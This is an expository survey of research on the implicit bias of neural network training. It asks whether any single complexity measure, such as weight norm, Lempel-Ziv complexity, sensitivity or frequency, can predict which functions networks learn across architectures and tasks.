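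Ranking functions instead of weights doesn't avoid the problem, because each nonzero weight vector of a single neuron computes a different function. A prior over functions can describe a learner only if the odds between two functions stay the same for every training set that both fit. The example violates this condition, because changing γ from 1 to 2 changes which function gradient flow learns, even though both functions fit both training sets. A larger network with random initial weights might still approximately follow a prior when averaged over many runs.

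Distance from the starting point approximately describes which solutions gradient descent prefers. For any activation that never decreases, Vardi and Shamir's proof shows that gradient flow never moves further away from any solution that fits the data. When it converges to a fit, its final distance from the starting point is therefore at most twice that of the nearest solution. The gap is far smaller in the three-example dataset, where the learned norm is only about 0.1% above the minimum even with γ = 5. If the activation is strictly increasing, as with a ReLU that keeps a small slope for negative inputs, gradient flow reaches the nearest solution exactly.

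When an output weight v is added, so that the model is v·max(0, w·x), a function of the weights can express only one preference of gradient descent, which is that training from near zero keeps v about equal to the length of w. This balance by itself doesn't favour small norms or sparse weights. The proof that a function of the weights can express no other preference relies on an assumption that Vardi and Shamir support with simulations.

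These examples may not represent ordinary data. In *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models with one or two ReLU neurons on random inputs with many more dimensions than training examples. With n examples and d independent input coordinates of equal variance, gradient descent ends at a distance of order √(n/d) from the minimum-norm solution. They call the two solutions very close but not identical. But the norm of the solution also shrinks roughly as √(n/d), because longer inputs need smaller weights to produce the same labels, so the gap may stay substantial relative to the solution.

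### Convex problems

The difficulty also arises outside nonlinear networks. *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (Dauber, Feder and colleagues, 2020) studies convex losses, where every local minimum is global. SGD provably generalizes on the problems the paper considers, but some other solutions with equally low training loss do not.

The simplest construction has two weights, and its loss is zero on the half-line of points (α, 1) with α at least 0. The nearest of these to the origin is (0, 1). Elsewhere the loss grows with a skewed measure of distance from the half-line, which makes the first steps from the origin drift to the right. With very small steps, gradient descent ends at about (0.19, 1), whereas with ordinary distance it would end at (0, 1). Both points solve both problems, so a fixed penalty that explained both outcomes would need to have the same value at both. The squared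 norm and other strongly convex penalties can't do this, because any such penalty would be lower at some other solution between the two points.

Dauber and colleagues extend this argument to every fixed penalty except some pathological ones. For each penalty the result covers, there is a convex problem on which another solution has a lower penalty than SGD's solution and no higher training loss.

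Strongly convex penalties fail to describe SGD's choice on some problems where the number of weights is comparable to the number of examples, even if the penalty can depend on the distribution of the data. Other penalties may describe SGD's choice without explaining why it generalizes. For one constructed distribution and any penalty, the solutions at least as good as SGD's on both training loss and penalty can form a set so large and rich that a learner picking from it arbitrarily could overfit on some other convex problem. These constructions show that a penalty can fail to explain generalization, but they are artificial and contain no neural networks, so they don't show that this happens in practice.

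### Penalties that depend on the data

Some of these results rule out even approximate descriptions. On Razin and Cohen's matrix, every norm ends up arbitrarily far above its minimum. The result for a single ReLU neuron excludes only an exact R that depends on the weights alone and works for every dataset. Vardi and Shamir therefore suggest looking for approximate penalties, or for ones that depend on the data in some simple way. They add "simple" because an exact data-dependent penalty always exists. It equals 0 for the weights that gradient flow returns on a given dataset and 1 for all others, so it only restates what gradient flow does.

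*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* offers a more informative way to search for a penalty, by estimating it from trained networks. The method starts with a family of candidate penalties, which may involve the weights, the activations or the data, and treats the trained weights as a minimum of the loss plus one of these penalties. At such a minimum, the gradients of the loss and the penalty sum to zero, which gives equations for the penalty's unknown coefficients. A good fit to a single trained network may only reflect the family's flexibility, so the useful test is whether coefficients estimated from some training runs predict the solutions of others.

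## Compressibility and frequency of the learned function

A complexity measure can score the function a network computes rather than its weights, for example by how well the function's list of outputs compresses or how often its output changes when the input changes slightly. These measures provide the best evidence that a single number can describe a network's bias. In small networks, random weights produce simple functions far more often than complex ones, and this preference predicts the complexity of the functions that training finds.

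### Lempel-Ziv complexity

Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity counts the new patterns in a string. To find them, one reads the string from left to right and cuts it into words, ending each word as soon as no copy of it starts earlier in the string.

A function of four binary inputs has 16 outputs. Listed in the numerical order of the inputs, from 0000 to 1111, the outputs of the function that copies its last input split into three words:

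0 | 1 | 01010101010101

The third word runs to the end because it keeps repeating what came two places before. An irregular string, 0110001011101001, splits into seven words:

0 | 1 | 10 | 001 | 0111 | 0100 | 1

Valle Pérez and colleagues use a version of the measure that averages the word counts from reading the string forwards and backwards, then multiplies by log₂ n, where n is the string's length. Each string has the same count in both directions, so the regular one scores 4 × 3 = 12 and the irregular one 4 × 7 = 28. A string of all 0s or all 1s scores log₂ n, which is 4 here. The score is useful for ranking short strings, but 28 isn't a realistic program length for the irregular string, which can be written out in 16 bits.

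A function's LZ complexity depends on the order in which we list its inputs. The parity of three bits is 01101001 when the inputs are in numerical order, which has a complexity of 15. If we sort the inputs by parity, the string becomes 00001111 and its complexity falls to 9. Any function would look simple if we sorted the inputs by its outputs.

Valle Pérez and colleagues list the inputs in numerical order and argue that the choice of order hardly matters as long as it is simple. This is true of Kolmogorov complexity, because a program can include a short sorting rule, but the LZ procedure can't use such a rule. Sorting the inputs by parity, for example, is simple, yet it cuts the parity function's LZ score by 40%.

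Reordering the inputs can change a function's LZ complexity. The function that copies the last of four inputs has an LZ complexity of 12, while the one that copies the second has 16. A fully connected network with random weights treats all its inputs alike, so it computes these two functions with equal probability. Some differences in LZ complexity therefore don't correspond to any difference in the network's bias.

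### Entropy, sensitivity, frequency and polynomial order

Four other measures look for different kinds of regularity:

- Output entropy measures how evenly the outputs divide between 0 and 1. If p is the fraction of 1s, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).
- Sensitivity is the chance that flipping one randomly chosen bit of a random input changes the output. It equals D/E, where E is the number of pairs of inputs that differ in one bit and D is the number of those pairs with different outputs.
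- Fourier frequency measures how fast the waves that make up a function oscillate. For Boolean functions, each wave is the parity of some set S of inputs, and its frequency is the size of S. The mean frequency is Σ |S|·c(S)², where c(S) is the average of (−1)^(f(x) + parity of S) over all inputs x.
- Polynomial order is the highest power needed to write the function as a polynomial. For one input this is the largest k with a nonzero coefficient in Σ cₖxᵏ, and for several inputs it is the largest number of variables multiplied together, counting repeats.

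These measures can disagree even on functions of four inputs.

| Function | LZ complexity | Entropy | Sensitivity | Mean frequency | Polynomial order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the last input | 12 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 only if all inputs are 1 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Parity | 28 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| The irregular string | 28 | 1 | 0.625 | 2.5 | 4 |

The second function is the simplest by every measure except polynomial order, where it ties with parity. Parity and the irregular string have the same LZ complexity, and both have the same entropy as a function that copies one input. Sensitivity and mean frequency always rank Boolean functions of the same inputs identically, because mean frequency is sensitivity times the number of inputs.

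### Why probable functions should be simple

The main theoretical argument for these measures is an upper limit on the probability that random weights compute a function:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

In experiments, K(f) is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, such as LZ complexity. The constants a and b depend on the network and the measure, but not on f. If a is 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the limit by a factor of 1,024.

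For true Kolmogorov complexity, the limit comes from turning the network into a code:

1. A short program can describe the architecture and the distribution of the random weights. From these it can work out P(f) for every function.
2. The program can then give each function a codeword of about −log₂ P(f) bits.
3. The program and the codeword for f together specify f. So K(f) is at most −log₂ P(f) + c, where c is roughly the length of the program.
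4. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c).

A function that random weights often produce must have a short description, because the network itself provides one. The argument is informative only if describing the network takes far fewer bits than describing a typical function. Valle Pérez and colleagues list further conditions for the practical version of the argument. For example, many weight settings must compute the same function, and the network must not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs, which have short programs but high LZ complexity.

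They also point out that the argument doesn't prove that a network is biased, because a network that computed all 2^128 functions of seven inputs with equal probability would also satisfy the limit. Researchers have to measure whether real networks favour simple functions.

### Random networks with seven inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues took up to ten billion random draws from the seven-input network mentioned earlier, which has two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons, and ranked the resulting functions by frequency. The function of rank r had a probability close to 1/(r ln 2^128), a formula with no adjustable constants. It gives the top function a probability of about 1%. If the pattern continued through all 2^128 functions, the least likely one would be about 39 orders of magnitude rarer than the top one, but ten billion draws can reveal only about the first ten orders.

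In a sample of 100 million draws, all the common functions had low LZ complexity. The same pattern appeared with three other measures, including the number of operations in a minimized Boolean expression and the critical sample ratio, which is the fraction of inputs with a neighbour that gets a different output. A four-layer convolutional network showed a similar pattern. In a test with 250 random weight settings and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the estimated probability of each resulting set of labels fell as the critical sample ratio rose.

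They then compared random sampling with training. For one fairly complex target function, they trained networks on sets of 118 examples and counted how often training produced each function. The counts agreed closely with the probabilities from a Gaussian-process approximation of random sampling, with some scatter. The agreement was much worse when they assumed smaller random weights in the approximation. They trained the networks with Adam and a version of SGD that concentrates on the examples the network gets wrong. They left out plain SGD, which failed to reach zero training error on this task.

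### Weakening the bias

Simple functions may be common in random networks without this being why trained networks generalize. To test this possibility, Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of the bias toward simple functions. They increased the standard deviation σ of the random weights from 1 to 8 in ten-layer networks whose neurons apply tanh, an S-shaped function. As σ increases, the network moves from an ordered regime, where similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers, to a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same paper, derives the limit in which every function becomes equally probable, as width, depth and σ all go to infinity.

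How much bias a network needs depends on how many complex functions there are. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), their total probability is proportional to

2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1 − α)K)

When α is 1, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. When α is 0.9, a function with complexity 20 is 2^90 times as probable as one with complexity 120, but there are so many more functions with complexity 120 that together they are about 1,000 times as probable as all those with complexity 20.

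The sampled networks behaved much like these two cases. With σ = 1, the probability was almost even across levels of LZ complexity. With σ = 8, nearly all of it was on complex functions, even though the simplest functions were an estimated 10^25 times as probable as the average function.

Mingard and colleagues trained σ = 1 and σ = 8 networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs, starting from 1,000 random initializations. The σ = 1 networks made far fewer errors on simple targets, but both kinds did badly on very complex ones. The functions found most often were typically simpler than the target for σ = 1 networks and more complex for σ = 8 networks.

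They also predicted the complexity of the learned functions without using information about gradient descent. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. With m = 64, a function that is wrong on one of the 128 inputs has a 61% chance of fitting, and one that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a 0.1% chance. At each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the five functions closest to the target, multiplied the average by the prior probability of that level, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. The predictions matched the main trends in the trained networks for three targets, several training-set sizes and both values of σ.

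This is impressive evidence for a single measure, but the prediction concerns only the complexity of the learned function. It groups together all functions with the same LZ complexity, so it can't be used to test whether the network is equally likely to learn any two of them. Making the prediction also requires knowing the target function in advance. Finally, raising σ makes networks more sensitive to small changes in the input, so the experiment doesn't establish whether LZ complexity or sensitivity better describes the bias that weakened.

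On MNIST and CIFAR-10, raising σ or adding layers also increased test error. Raising σ made random networks more complex on MNIST images, as measured by the critical sample ratio instead of LZ complexity. Mingard and colleagues propose simplicity bias to explain why networks with more weights than training examples generalize at all. They treat the differences between networks that already generalize well as a separate question, which may depend on other biases, including the optimiser's.

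### Simple functions that networks rarely compute

The bound limits how probable a complex function can be, but doesn't guarantee that a simple one is probable. A short program may compute a function that few or no settings of the network's weights compute, as with "exactly one of a and b" in the earlier two-input network.

Valle Pérez and colleagues cite a result that functions drawn at random usually have probabilities close to the upper limit. This doesn't rule out simple functions with probabilities far below the limit, because random weights rarely produce them. For example, a simple function with a probability of 10^(−30) would almost certainly not appear in a sample of ten billion networks.

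Parity is a good test because it has a short program. Mingard and colleagues report in the 2023 version that trained networks can do worse than chance on it. LZ complexity partly hides this problem because it gives parity a high score, equal to that of the irregular string in the four-input case. This score matches the network's difficulty only because LZ complexity also fails to capture the pattern in parity. A better approximation to Kolmogorov complexity would give parity a low score, and so would predict the network's performance here less well.

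### Does the choice of measure matter?

The researchers who ran these experiments argue that the choice among reasonable measures shouldn't matter much. If a result holds for LZ complexity, Boolean expressions and sensitivity, it probably doesn't depend on the quirks of any one of them, so it would probably hold for the ideal measure too. Valle Pérez and colleagues write that there is "nothing fundamental about LZ". All their measures correlated with one another and had the same overall relationship with probability, although the values of a and b differed. Mingard and colleagues add that sensitivity also correlates with other measures in transformers and in LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences.

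This is a good argument for the overall trend. If the common functions are simple by four different measures, the trend is unlikely to be an artifact of LZ complexity. But measures can agree about extreme cases, such as constant functions and random strings, and still disagree about functions in between. Agreement is also weaker evidence when two measures are closely related mathematically, as sensitivity and mean frequency are.

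In one experiment, Valle Pérez and colleagues trained networks only on targets with an output entropy of exactly 1, meaning that half the outputs were 1s. The error still varied considerably and tended to rise with the target's LZ complexity. Entropy therefore did not capture the whole bias, since it was the same for every target.

LZ complexity has a similar limitation. Trained networks did better than chance on targets with the maximum LZ complexity that random networks had generated. On truly random targets, they did no better than a learner that picks at random among the functions that fit the training data, and sometimes worse. Valle Pérez and colleagues conclude that the network's bias involves a stronger notion of simplicity than LZ complexity.

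The evidence for agreement also comes mostly from functions of bits. Mingard and colleagues knew of no such comparison on MNIST or CIFAR-10 when they wrote the 2023 version. Moving from bits to images is a significant step because images have distances between them. A list of labels doesn't show which images are close together, so the same list could come from a smooth function or a very jagged one.

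*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) found that two reasonable-sounding measures gave different results on larger image models, specifically versions of CLIP. The first adds up how much the output changes along a straight path from one image to another. The second splits the images into coarse and fine detail and divides the model's sensitivity to coarse detail by its sensitivity to fine detail. A higher ratio means a stronger preference for low frequencies.

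To strengthen the simplicity bias, they replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 version of CLIP with progressively smoother functions. After fine-tuning, the first measure stayed between 0.31 and 0.32 at every level of smoothing, while the frequency ratio rose steadily from 1.59 to 2.42. In a ResNet-101 version, the ratio rose overall but dipped at one intermediate level, and the first measure again showed no consistent trend.

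Chang and colleagues argue that the first measure depends on the size of the outputs as well as on complexity. Doubling a model's outputs doubles the measure without making the function more complicated. Their test somewhat favours a frequency measure, because they changed the bias by making the activation functions smoother. Still, a researcher using only the first measure would have concluded that the change had no clear effect.

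They also found that the best amount of simplicity bias depends on the task. Models with a stronger bias tended to do better on images unlike the training data, while more complex models resisted direct adversarial attacks better.

### Fitting polynomials between data points

A newer measure takes the idea of polynomial order to large networks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, choose two data points, record the network's outputs along the straight line between them, and fit a polynomial to the results. They write the polynomial as a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, which are standard curves T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on that bend more as the number rises. If cₖ is the coefficient of Tₖ, the "effective degree" is

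ED = Σ k·|cₖ|

averaged over many pairs of points. For example, 2T₁ has an effective degree of 2, while T₁ + 0.5T₃ has 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. Ordinary polynomial order would jump from 1 to 3 even if the coefficient of T₃ were tiny, whereas effective degree changes only slightly.

Effective degree doubles when all the outputs double, as does the first measure in the CLIP experiments. Dividing effective degree by Σ |cₖ| removes this dependence on scale and gives 1 and 1.67 for the two examples.

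Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 under 27 combinations of settings, with three runs of each. Effective degree correlated at 0.94 with the generalization gap, higher than the parameter norm or either of two versions of sharpness did. They reported the version of effective degree that correlated best, and likewise the best radius for sharpness. The correlation pools all 27 combinations, so part of it may come from settings that affect both effective degree and the gap, as in the earlier example of network depth.

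Effective degree also tracked grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to answer new questions correctly. In small networks trained on division modulo 97, effective degree rose during memorization, peaked near the point where the loss on new examples dropped, and then fell, while the parameter norm kept rising.

Stronger evidence comes from using effective degree as a penalty during training, which raised the test accuracy of a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 from 87.8% to 90.8%. This version also used the correct labels at the ends of each path, but accuracy still rose to 90.0% without them. These results make it more likely that effective degree is related to a cause of good generalization and isn't only a by-product of it.

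Effective degree hasn't passed the strong test for scoring trained networks, though. In versions of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, the training recipe shifted both effective degree and the generalization gap, so Zhang and colleagues calculated correlations separately for each type of recipe. Networks with the same effective degree could therefore have different expected gaps if their recipes differed. Zhang and colleagues also found that the penalty can fail when the simplest feature in the data is not the one that works reliably in new conditions.

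### Compression with a changing amount of data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, study how a network chooses between such features. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. With N examples, the total length for a predictor p is

L(p) + N·d(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor and d(p) is the average number of bits needed to encode each label with its help. The first cost is fixed, while the second grows with the data.

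Suppose a rule based on colour takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per label to encode, while a rule based on shape takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.2. The colour rule gives the shorter total until the number of examples, N, reaches 900/0.3 = 3,000, after which the shape rule does. The preferred rule changes even though the complexity of each rule stays the same. In this account, predicting which rule a network will use therefore requires knowing how well each rule predicts the labels and how many examples there are, as well as how complex each rule is.

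Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks that also helped predict the label. In one set of experiments, networks relied on colour when data were scarce and switched to the shape of the digit as the training set grew. In another, more data made them switch from shape to the watermarks, which were more predictive but required memorizing many patterns. This switch made the networks less reliable when the watermarks no longer matched the labels. Across all the configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

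To estimate L(p), the researchers trained the same kind of network on data where only one feature was informative. They then added up how much worse it predicted successive new examples than the final network did. A feature counts as simple if the network needs few examples to learn it. Estimating L(p) this way is practical for real networks, but it makes L(p) depend on the architecture, the initial weights and the optimiser.

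The prediction is partly circular, since it is that a network will favor features that the same kind of network learns quickly. It could still have failed, because Marty and colleagues measured each feature separately and then predicted what would happen when the features competed. But the method can't explain why one feature is easier for a network to learn than another, and the order could change with a different architecture. Near the switching points, the real networks also changed gradually and used both features at once, whereas the theory compares predictors that each use a separate set of features.

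## Architectures that match in complexity and differ in what they learn

The most direct test of whether one number captures an architecture's bias is to hold that number fixed, change the architecture and see whether the results change. Few experiments do this cleanly, but several come close and suggest that the results often change.

### The complexity of untrained networks

Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues measured the bias of architectures without any training in *Neural Redshift* (2024). Their method has three steps:

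1. Draw random weights for a network with two inputs and one output.
2. Compute the output at every point of a 64 × 64 grid of inputs. The 4,096 outputs can be displayed as a greyscale image.
3. Score the grid by its average Fourier frequency, its average polynomial order and its LZ complexity (after rounding the outputs to ten levels).

The three scores agreed closely across random networks. They depended strongly on the network's components.

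| Component | Complexity with random weights |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Low at every depth and weight size |
| Tanh, Gaussian or sine activations | Rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| Layer normalization (rescaling a layer's values to mean 0 and standard deviation 1) | No longer depends on weight size |
| Residual connections (as in ResNets) | Among the lowest, for every activation and depth |
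| Gating (multiplying two internal signals together) | Rises with depth and weight size, even with ReLU |
| Greater width | Unchanged |

ReLU and tanh networks differ partly because the two functions respond differently to rescaled inputs. Rescaling a ReLU's input only rescales its output, but multiplying a tanh's input by 10 turns a gentle slope into nearly a step. Large weights therefore make a tanh network's function more jagged, while a ReLU network's function keeps roughly the same shape.

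So a bias towards simplicity is a property of certain popular components, and networks without them can lack it. Teney and colleagues built an architecture with no bias towards any frequency. Its trainable weights set the heights and offsets of a fixed collection of sine waves. It fitted its training data perfectly, but its predictions on all other inputs looked random.

They propose that each architecture has a preferred level of complexity, which can be seen when its weights are random. Training moves the learned function away from this level, but an architecture with a higher preferred level still learns a more complex function. Of two architectures, the one whose learned function is closer in complexity to the target function should generalize better, so a lower preferred level isn't always better. This is an unusually precise claim about summarising an architecture with one number.

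Different functions can have the same average frequency, though. A function with equal parts of frequency 2 and frequency 10 has an average of 6, as does a function with only frequency 6. Teney and colleagues found that this problem did not arise in their random networks, whose frequencies always clustered around a single peak. But the images from different activation functions had distinctive patterns that none of the three scores captured.

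### Tuning complexity to fit the target

To test their proposal on trained networks, they used a task based on remainders. The input is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depends on whether the remainder when their sum is divided by M falls in the lower half of its range. The pattern of labels repeats each time the sum increases by M, so a smaller M means a higher-frequency target. They used M = 10, 7 and 4.

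The networks had four layers and a width of 128. Teney and colleagues adjusted a network's preferred complexity by multiplying the input of every activation function by a constant, so that tanh(z) became tanh(αz). Larger constants gave more complex functions at initialization.

ReLU networks generalized when M was 10. On the two harder versions, they could fit the training data but did badly on new inputs. Some networks with other activations solved all three versions with the right constant, and with Gaussian activations the best constant grew as the target's frequency rose. An experiment on images of digits beside a band of colour gave a similar result. Networks with low initial complexity relied on the colour, while those with intermediate complexity learned the digit best.

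These results support matching an architecture to its target. But some activation functions failed on the remainder task at every setting of the constant, so matching complexity was not enough. Teney and colleagues conclude that an architecture's biases are "clearly not fully captured by any of our measures of complexity".

A preliminary experiment in the same paper gives a more specific example of a difference the scores don't capture. ReLU and tanh networks both learned high-frequency waves first and then trained on lower-frequency ones. Early in the second stage, the tanh networks still produced much more high-frequency output than the ReLU networks did.

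To find out why, Teney and colleagues shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement. The ReLU networks went back to computing simple functions, while the tanh networks stayed partly complex. ReLU networks had stored the complexity in the arrangement of their weights, and tanh networks had stored some of it in the sizes. Enough further training removed the effect of the first stage, so the difference was temporary, but a complexity score for the learned function could not have predicted it.

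### Learning the activation function

In their 2025 follow-up, Teney and colleagues learned the activation function from data. They represented it as a curve of straight segments joining about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with the curve fixed. An outer loop adjusted the curve to reduce the loss on held-out data, then restarted training with new random weights. Finally, they froze the curve and trained new networks with it in the ordinary way.

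They measured the complexity of the resulting networks by total variation, which is how much the output moves up and down on the way from one training example to another:

TV = average over pairs of training examples x₁ and x₂ of ∫ |f′(x)| dx along the straight path from x₁ to x₂

In practice, they evaluate the network at 100 points on each of 200 paths. On each path, they subtract the straight line joining the first and last outputs, then add up the absolute changes between consecutive points. Outputs of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 score 0 because they lie on a line. Outputs of 0, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 1 score 2.

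Teney and colleagues found that total variation closely followed a Fourier-based measure on tanh networks. But like the first measure in the CLIP experiments, total variation doubles when the outputs double. It also gives the same score to one bump of height 1 and ten bumps of height 0.1. Scores from different datasets aren't comparable, because the examples in one dataset may lie further apart than those in another.

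Learned activations helped much more when a network had to predict the class as a number on a scale than in ordinary image classification. More complex networks tended to be more accurate on the number-prediction task. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activations had different accuracies at the same total variation. This is the most direct evidence that equally complex networks can have different biases, since the task and the data were also the same. But the evidence is limited by its measure of complexity, because two networks with equal total variation could still differ in another kind, such as the number of bumps.

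The results on tabular data suggest that such a score leaves out the direction of a function's boundaries. Across 16 datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees of yes-or-no questions about single columns. Learned activations closed this gap. The best networks also had a separate learned activation for each input column, and they sometimes beat the trees. When Teney and colleagues plotted the functions these networks had learned, they found the same sharp, axis-parallel boundaries that decision trees produce.

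A decision tree can split data on whether someone's age is above 40, which puts a boundary at a right angle to the age axis. It needs many small steps to follow a diagonal boundary in age and income. Both boundaries are equally simple straight lines, and a function that jumps at either one jumps once along any path that crosses it. A measure of how much the output changes along such paths is therefore a poor guide to how easily a tree can fit the boundary.

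The most accurate networks also had higher total variation than the ReLU networks, so their advantage may have come partly from greater complexity, not only from direction. The best level of complexity varied across datasets.

The largest improvement came on 22 algorithmic tasks, such as adding two numbers modulo 27. A single activation function learned on all the tasks together averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. Activations learned on single tasks averaged 54.0%. For modular addition, the learned activations looked like sine waves whose frequency depended on the version of the task. This shape suits modular addition because the target also repeats. But Teney and colleagues did not hold complexity fixed here, so the improvement could come from a preference for repetition, a preference for higher complexity, or both.

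### Equally simple tasks

Instead of matching the networks, one can match the tasks. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, built a family of image tasks that differ only in direction. Each image is

x = εyv + w

where y is the label (1 or −1), v is a fixed pattern of pixels, ε is the pattern's strength, and w is random noise with no component along v. A network has to detect whether the image contains the pattern or its negative. Every task has a linear solution with the same margin, and rotating the space of images turns any one of the tasks into any other. A complexity measure that rotation doesn't affect must therefore give all the solutions the same score.

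Several standard convolutional networks nevertheless learned only some of these tasks. With 10,000 training images, most of the networks fitted nearly all the training labels for every pattern but generalized for only some patterns, and which ones depended on the architecture. DenseNet, a very large network, succeeded on only a few and did worse than logistic regression, a plain linear classifier.

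Much of the difference came from pooling layers, which combine neighbouring values into one. Averaging them, for example, erases a pattern that alternates between 1 and −1 from pixel to pixel. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the pooling layers, performance varied much less across the patterns.

They also found a way to predict which patterns suit an architecture by measuring how the outputs of networks with random weights respond to small changes in the input. This gives a list of directions, ordered from the easiest for the architecture to separate to the hardest. For a 32 × 32 greyscale image, the list has 1,024 entries.

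Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021), in *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning*, later trained networks on a task they could solve using either a simple feature or a complex one. The researchers divided the CIFAR-10 photographs into two groups of five classes and added a channel containing a simple linear pattern that also revealed the label.

Fully connected networks always used the pattern. Two convolutional networks, LeNet and ResNet-18, used it only when its direction came early in the network's ordered list. When it came late, they ignored the pattern and classified the photographs, which required a nonlinear function and gave worse test accuracy. A convolutional network can therefore learn a nonlinear function even when a linear one fits all the data. The researchers set the strength of the noise to make the switch clear, so the experiment doesn't measure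 how often networks make this choice on natural data.

### Transformers and noisy inputs

The comparisons so far involve small networks or image classifiers. For transformers, the architecture behind current language models, sensitivity is the usual candidate for a single measure because they tend to learn functions with low sensitivity. The figures below give the average number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped, without dividing by the total number of input bits.

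In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on bit strings with random errors, using labels computed from the error-free strings. In one experiment, the true function and a far less sensitive one predicted these labels almost equally well, and the transformers learned the less sensitive one. When the researchers added a loss term that rewarded sensitivity, transformers could find the true function, but only when the term's strength fell within a narrow range. This is good evidence that sensitivity describes part of a transformer's bias.

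LSTMs also failed to find the true function, but they failed by memorizing their training examples. The two architectures therefore learned very different functions on the same task.

Sensitivity was a poorer guide to which targets transformers could learn. Some transformers learned the parity of 4 bits out of 20 despite the errors, although that function has a sensitivity of 4. They generally failed on random functions of five to eight bits, which have an average sensitivity of only 2.5 to 4. Peters and colleagues explain this difference by how well other functions predict the labels from the corrupted strings. No other function predicts them better than parity does when parity is the target, but when the target is a random function, another function usually does better and tends to be less sensitive. Predicting what a transformer learns therefore requires knowing both how sensitive the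 target is and how well the alternatives fit.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compares transformers with fully connected networks on features that also use parity. Each feature has d bits, and the label is the parity of about half of them. The network has to learn which half. Increasing d makes the feature harder to learn. In some experiments, the feature agrees with the label only part of the time.

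The transformers coped better than the fully connected networks with unreliable features but worse with large ones. Paren attributes both differences to one trait, a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. Such a bias would stop a network from memorizing noise and would also make complicated features harder to learn. Under this explanation, a single number could describe both results.

The experiment wasn't designed to test that description. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the fully connected network, and the two also differed in learning rate and regularisation. Paren chose sizes at which each architecture sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and did not match the architectures on any measure of complexity.

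Some of the transformers' failures also reflected slow training. After 10,000 steps on 80,000 examples of an 18-bit feature, the transformer labelled 50.6% of its training examples correctly, which is about chance. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the transformer learned the same feature perfectly. Until a network fits its training data, we can't tell which of the functions that fit the data it tends to learn.

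In Paren's experiments, both architectures reliably learned the parity of 8 bits in a 16-bit string from 8,000 examples. Those examples cover only some of the 65,536 possible strings, so many other functions also fit them. One such function memorizes the training labels and answers 0 for every other string. Its sensitivity is below 2, compared with 8 for the parity, so it would be wrong to predict here that the networks learn the least sensitive function that fits. A measure closer to Kolmogorov complexity would do better, because parity has a much shorter program than the memorizing function.

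### Could a better number separate these cases?

One objection is that these measures are crude. Two networks with equal total variation on SVHN may get different scores from a better measure, which would explain the differences in what they learn. The objection has some merit, since averages of frequencies and sums of changes have known limitations. Possible replacements include local volume and the description length that Marty and colleagues estimate from how quickly a network learns a feature.

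But Sterkenburg's objection to empty simplicity claims applies here too, because the reply can never fail if its defenders can choose the measure after seeing the results. A fair test requires them to name the measure first and calculate it without running the training whose outcome it is supposed to predict.

If two architectures trained on the same data make opposite choices between the same two functions, no complexity measure that ranks functions in the same order for every architecture can be right about both. Such a result would count against every measure of this kind, including ones nobody has proposed yet. The experiment with photographs and patterns comes close to this. When ResNet-18 chooses the photographs, no single ranking can account for both that choice and the fully connected network's choice of the linear pattern.

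This objection does not apply to a measure that depends on the architecture, such as the description length just mentioned, because such a measure could assign the pattern a low value for one network and a high value for the other.

A similar test applies to numbers that summarize an architecture. According to *Neural Redshift*, the architecture closest to the target's complexity generalizes best. If any three architectures are placed on a line in order of complexity, the one furthest from the target is always at one end, so the middle one should never do worst. If each of the three does worst on some task, no three different numbers can fit this rule. Giving two of them the same number would not help much, because the number would then fail to explain why their results differ.

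Figures in the 2025 paper by Teney and colleagues appear to show this pattern. Teney and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers to predict image classes as numbers, and tested each learned activation function on datasets other than the one it was learned on.

| Activation function | MNIST | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 76.7% | 73.9% | 42.9% | 16.1% |
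| Learned on FashionMNIST | 64.3% | 75.1% | 39.7% | 23.7% |
| Learned on SVHN | 61.0% | 73.2% | 54.1% | 19.2% |

ReLU does worst on CIFAR-10, the FashionMNIST activation does worst on SVHN, and the SVHN activation does worst on MNIST. Each trails the next-worst activation by a little over three percentage points.

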